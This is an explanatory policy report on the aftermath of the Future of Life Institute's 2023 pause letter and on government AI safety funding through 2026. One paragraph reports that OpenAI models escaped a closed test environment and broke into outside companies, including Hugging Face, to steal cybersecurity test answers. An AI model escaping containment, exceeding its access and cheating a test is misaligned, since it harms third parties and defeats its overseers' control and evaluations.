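Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told Axios that the letter "hurts the cause". He argued that FLI had implied that only the signatories cared about humanity, and so had lost credibility with the developers it needed to persuade. *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he also opposed the pause itself, arguing that larger models could be more sophisticated and therefore safer, and that people had not waited for seat belts and crumple zones before they started driving. In City A.M.'s *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as ‘anti-humanist’*, he added that bad actors would ignore a pause and leave good ones behind.

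Hoffman was an early investor in OpenAI and a co-founder of the chatbot company Inflection AI, which had raised $1.3 billion that June, so a pause would have cost him money. His comparison with cars still has merit. Engineers could learn from crashes because each one killed a few people and left everyone else free to improve the design. The same is true of many of the harms of AI, and for those a six-month halt to training looks excessive, but the comparison fails for the irreversible loss of control that FLI and Yudkowsky feared.

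### Did the letter lead to the UK summit or the AI Act?

In the anniversary release, the Future of Life Institute said its letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and listed what had happened since, including congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the AI Act. But these events also came after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which alone gave governments plenty of reason to act.

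Little evidence links the letter to the UK summit of November 2023. The 12 European legislators had asked for a global summit while discussing the letter, but they addressed von der Leyen and Biden. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British summit in June. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) places his announcement in the context of alarm over a different document, a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Tegmark's account suggests that FLI's letter may have made that statement easier to sign, but this is a guess. After Sunak's announcement, FLI tried to shape the summit by publishing recommendations and urging Britain to invite China. Britain did invite China, but it is unclear whether it did so because of FLI's advice.

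The link to the AI Act is better documented. In a public statement, the legislators negotiating the law mentioned the letter and promised rules for foundation models. The Act that the Parliament passed in March 2024 contains such rules, but calls these models general-purpose AI models. Yet the legislators wrote only that they "took note" of the letter. They said they had reconsidered their draft because powerful AI had come into public use and improved rapidly over the previous year. The letter probably helped them argue for rules they already had reason to want, but their statement does not show whether the Act would have included those rules without it.

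### Later calls for a slowdown

FLI's next major appeal, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. The proposed ban has no time limit, which avoids the complaint that six months is too short. But it is harder to apply than a compute threshold, because nobody can know before a training run whether the result will be superintelligent.

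In 2026 AI companies began to talk about slowing down. On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described Anthropic as the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic thought the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause", though it did not propose an immediate stop, and it promised research on the systems that a credible pause would need.

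The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that studies digital policy, quoted that passage and rejected it. The group made a more general version of Rounds's objection, arguing that every government and company would have to comply, that rival states would not open their most advanced technology to inspection, and that nobody could force a large country to stop even if inspectors caught it cheating. It thinks research on verification misses the difficulty, which is getting rivals to commit. This problem is serious but perhaps not fatal. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of each other's missiles under treaties that no higher authority could enforce, though only after decades of negotiation, and missiles are easier to count than training runs.

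An accident in July made the subject more urgent. OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. No leading company is known to have come closer to what the letter requested, but FLI wanted a joint and verifiable halt, and OpenAI was acting alone in response to its own accident.

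A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it by 29 July, and the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) soon reported more than 1,300 signatures. In 2023, FLI's list of prominent signatories did not include the chief executives of the three leading laboratories. This time Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

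The employees asked for much less than FLI had. According to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they did not call on any company to slow down now. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems design their own successors. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one. Government support for technical tools could well include research money, so the employees came closer to FLI's funding request than most officials had in 2023. But they named no sum, and tools for verifying a slowdown are only a small part of technical safety research. Congressman Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey endorsed the statement in August. In Gottheimer (2026),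 *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, he also called for mandatory rules.

FLI noted that the new calls came three years after its own. Hoffman's prediction that the letter would alienate developers looks weaker now that so many of them want the means to slow down. But by Axios's account, the statement followed disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI about what their models could do, and there is no sign that the employees were responding to the 2023 letter.

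The signatories said that competition prevented any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3 points and a race at 1. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred 3. Checks and penalties could make cheating worth less than 3, but the companies would need an outside body to apply them.

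The same pressure may explain why companies have backed away from promises to pause voluntarily. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for FLI's AI Safety Index of summer 2026. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. FLI campaigns on this issue and several of the reviewers share its fears, so the grades are open to dispute, but it is easier to check whether a company has removed a written commitment.

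No government had ordered a halt to training by December 2026, but the US government did interrupt the use of finished models. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. Neither company stopped training its next models as a result. An executive order in June had also told federal agencies to set a threshold, based on tests of what a model can do, for "covered frontier models", which developers could voluntarily submit for review before release. Unlike the compute threshold FLI had suggested, such tests come after training, so officials can keep a finished model from customers but cannot stop a developer from making it.

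## What became of the call for public research funding?

Governments have put more money into technical AI safety research since April 2023, most clearly in Britain, but the sums are small compared with their overall spending on AI. Much of the funding they announce for AI safety also pays for other work, such as testing companies' models or writing standards. Several of the programmes were already under way when FLI published its brief, and no government is known to have said that the brief influenced its funding.

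### Britain's taskforce and its successor

On 24 April 2023, 12 days after the brief appeared, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce was at first meant mainly to strengthen British capability, with safety as one aim among several. Its priorities changed after ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair in June. Hogarth had signed the pause letter, and in April he had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI". He recruited researchers to study the risks of the most advanced models. In November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025.

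UK AISI is best known for testing powerful models before companies release them, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes its job that way. Testers might check whether a model can help an amateur break into a computer network. Developing better tests would count as research under FLI's heading of "robustness and assurance". Running the same tests on each new model is closer to inspection, which may reveal that a model is dangerous without showing how to make it safe.

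In October 2026 the government promised UK AISI another £120 million. According to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), this was a fifth of a package worth about £600 million. The largest part went to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million went to cyber defence. Those projects protect people from what others might do with AI, but do not make AI systems more reliable or easier to understand. The government did not announce how UK AISI would divide its £120 million between testing and research. Reuters noted that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses the year before, about 75 times UK AISI's new funding.

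### The Alignment Project

The British programme closest to FLI's request is the Alignment Project, through which UK AISI gives grants to outside researchers. The UK government announced it in July 2025, with over £15 million in funding, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each and a share of up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

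By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million, and UK AISI had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. That is about £450,000 per project, though the real average may be lower because the government was planning a second round of grants for the summer and may have kept some of the money for it. If a researcher cost £150,000 a year (an illustrative figure), £27 million would employ 180 people for one year, a substantial but temporary addition to a field that had perhaps 600 technical researchers in 2025.

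Some of this money is private. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million, or about 21% of the total. That leaves at most £21.4 million from public sources, an average of about £357,000 per project. The public share is probably smaller, since Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and several philanthropic funders also support the programme and the government did not publish what each gave. The public backers include UK Research and Innovation, which funds most British university research, and government bodies in Canada and Australia.

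Another public backer, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, runs its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. It funds research on mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits.

### American research grants

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had a grant programme for AI safety before FLI asked for one. In February 2023 it invited proposals for $20 million of research on "safe learning-enabled systems", in partnership with the private funder Open Philanthropy. It announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, that October. The grants funded what FLI meant by technical safety research, though part of the money was private.

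In May 2023, NSF and its partners committed a much larger sum, $140 million, to seven new AI institutes at universities, but this funding had less to do with safety. One institute studies trustworthy AI and another cybersecurity, while others work on subjects such as farming and education. Annual federal spending on the institutes then fell from $118.5 million in fiscal 2023 to $69 million in fiscal 2024, according to NITRD, the government's coordinating office for computing research. (The US fiscal year ends in September of the year it is named after.) Most of the drop came from the Department of Agriculture, which cut its contribution from $40 million to $8 million.

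NSF's total AI budget was about $636 million in fiscal 2024, but the budget doesn't show how much of that went to safety. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of its fiscal 2026 budget request, lists "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making" as one of many topics, alongside computer vision, robotics and new chips. NSF requested $655 million for AI in fiscal 2026. Within that higher total, it proposed cutting AI spending in its computer science directorate from $342 million to $285 million and raising it in biology from $20 million to $50 million. This change favours using AI in other sciences over studying how AI works.

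The Trump administration came closer to FLI's wording in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave). DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would lead it, together with NSF and the government's AI testing centre. The plan did not specify any funding for the programme, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that it did not bind the agencies.

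### How much does the American testing centre get?

The testing centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. It evaluates models and helps develop standards, but awards little research funding.

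The US institute's budget has always been small. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter AI rules, found in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI Safety* (2024) that the institute had at most $10 million, less than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore had announced for theirs. The center acknowledged that the comparison was rough, because some countries had announced money for several years at once and its annual figure for the EU assumed that the budget would last five years.

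Published figures for US CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding range from $10 million to $15 million, and the appropriations text supports the lowest. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending act, in which Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million for US CAISI. The statement is not part of the act, but the text in the Congressional Record's *Volume 172, Number 5* (2026) includes a section that gives it effect in allocating the funds, so $10 million was a ceiling. IFP gets $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan that a government technology fund spread over two years. NIST's budget office uses a starting figure of $11 million, and the reason for the extra million is unclear.

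Sources also disagree about how much the administration requested for US CAISI for fiscal 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) reports $27 million, while NIST's slides, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), give $28 million. The administration wanted to raise NIST's AI budget by $17 million, with $16.05 million to expand US CAISI and $0.95 million for general adjustments. Adding $16.05 million to the starting figure of $11 million gives about $27 million, while adding the full $17 million gives $28 million, so the figure in NIST's slides appears to include the adjustments.

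IFP estimated that US CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan assigned to it. It listed the centre's tasks, estimated how many people each would need, and budgeted about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. It then added computing, outside contracts and support staff. A reduced version of the centre, able to run basic tests and write basic standards, would cost $26 million, roughly what the administration requested. IFP was arguing for a bigger budget, and a narrower reading of the plan would give a lower figure. Even with $84 million, US CAISI would not be a major funder of research, because IFP budgeted only about $7 million for contracts and grants, or 10% of staff and overhead costs.

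Both parties in Congress have shown some interest in paying more. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to give US CAISI a permanent basis in law. Its sponsor was Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had doubted the pause in 2023. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he thought nobody could yet know the right amount. Even if the bill passes, Congress must still appropriate the money each year. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

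None of this had produced a larger budget by early December 2026. Congress had not passed its spending bills for fiscal 2027, and agencies were running on stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST but does not specify an amount for US CAISI.

In April 2026, the administration requested $5 million for US CAISI to research and publish evaluations of advanced models. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in which the senator raised reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. The economic case for public funding is much weaker if nobody outside the government can use the results.

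### Safety money beside other AI money

The federal government spent $3.12 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2023, by NITRD's count, and $2.98 billion in fiscal 2024. The US AI Safety Institute's $10 million was about 0.3% of the 2024 figure. Counting safety research elsewhere in the government would raise that share, but agencies do not report it separately.

The gap widened in July 2026, when Kratsios announced $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, the administration's effort to speed up scientific research with AI. This is 500 times US CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026. The money will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities. Some of it could reach projects that make AI more reliable, but that is not its purpose. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that the money will come from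 the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, so not all of it is new.

NSF may have little money to spare. The administration proposed to cut its budget from $8.75 billion to just under $4 billion in fiscal 2027, and NSF estimated that it would then fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. Proposals for interpretability research would face the same odds. Congress looks unlikely to agree to the full cut. House appropriators proposed $7 billion and Senate appropriators proposed $8.83 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

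### Canada and the European Union

Canada announced C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute in April 2024. Part of this pays for research through CIFAR, a research organisation that governments and private donors support. Four projects joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, each with C$165,000 for a year and the possibility of a second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One team will try to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. These safety research grants brought CIFAR's programme to 16 projects.

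The EU has focused mainly on regulation. Its AI Office, set up in 2024, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so a large part of its budget pays for supervision. The EU's research programmes also fund work on trustworthy AI, a much broader category than the research FLI described.

### What happened to the 25% proposal?

No government is known to have adopted FLI's proposal that national AI laboratories spend at least a quarter of their resources on safety. The obvious American candidate for such a requirement was NAIRR, the planned national computing resource, which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. Its first call for projects gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This may have given safety researchers a good deal of computing, but it did not guarantee them any in later rounds. NSF's account of the pilot mentions no share for safety and describes the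 full NAIRR as infrastructure to "drive US AI innovation and discovery".

Congress gave the NAIRR pilot $30 million for fiscal 2026. A quarter of that would have been $7.5 million, or three-quarters of US CAISI's appropriation. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for another Obernolte bill, which would make NAIRR permanent. Obernolte said researchers needed it to develop "safe and trustworthy AI", but his main concern was that advanced research might otherwise happen only inside large companies.

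Britain built a similar computing network, the AI Research Resource, and promised its safety institute priority access. Priority access helps government researchers run large experiments, but it is not a quota, and it does little for safety researchers at universities, who must compete with everyone else for computing time.

FLI itself seems to have stopped using the number. Brakel (2023), in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*, asked governments to increase public funding for AI safety research, without naming a sum or percentage. He wanted more scientists in the field and more computing power for them, so that academics could study large models instead of leaving this to companies. He also suggested an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre that many countries fund together. FLI's draft declaration for the summit included the funding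 request. The final Bletchley Declaration supported scientific research on AI risks but did not commit countries to spend more on it. Aguirre repeated the request in 2024, also without a figure.

### Did the brief cause any of this spending?

The brief was published on 12 April 2023, so it cannot have led to any programme that a government had planned before then. The table shows when the main programmes first became public.

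| Programme | What it mainly pays for | First public plan |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's AI institutes | General AI research | 2019 |
| NAIRR | Shared computing for AI research | By January 2023 |
| NSF's safety grants | Safety research | February 2023 |
| UK taskforce | AI capability at first, later testing and safety research | March 2023 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Testing and standards | November 2023 |
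| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Safety research and testing | April 2024 |
| Alignment Project | Safety research | July 2025 |

The British government announced its taskforce on 13 March, in an update to its national security strategy, nine days before the date on the letter and a month before the brief. The £100 million followed the brief by less than two weeks, which makes this the case most likely to be mistaken for a response to it.

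The letter came early enough that it could have influenced the later programmes, but there is little evidence that it did. Neither of the UK government's announcements about the Alignment Project mentions FLI. The first cites the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chaired, as evidence that AI is advancing quickly. Ministers and legislators who did name FLI, such as Scully and the 12 members of the European Parliament, were responding to the letter and its call for a pause. By the time the Alignment Project began, governments had also seen two more years of rapid progress in AI and heard similar warnings from many other people.

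FLI's best claim to influence concerns how Britain used its money. Between April and November 2023, the taskforce shifted from building British AI towards studying the dangers of the most advanced models, under its chairman, Hogarth, who had signed the letter. The letter had helped raise public alarm about AI, which may have made ministers more willing to appoint him and accept the change. But his appointment could be explained just as well by his own essay, which had made him a prominent voice on the subject. In either case, FLI's connection to the change is through the letter and one of its signatories, not the brief's recommendation on research funding.
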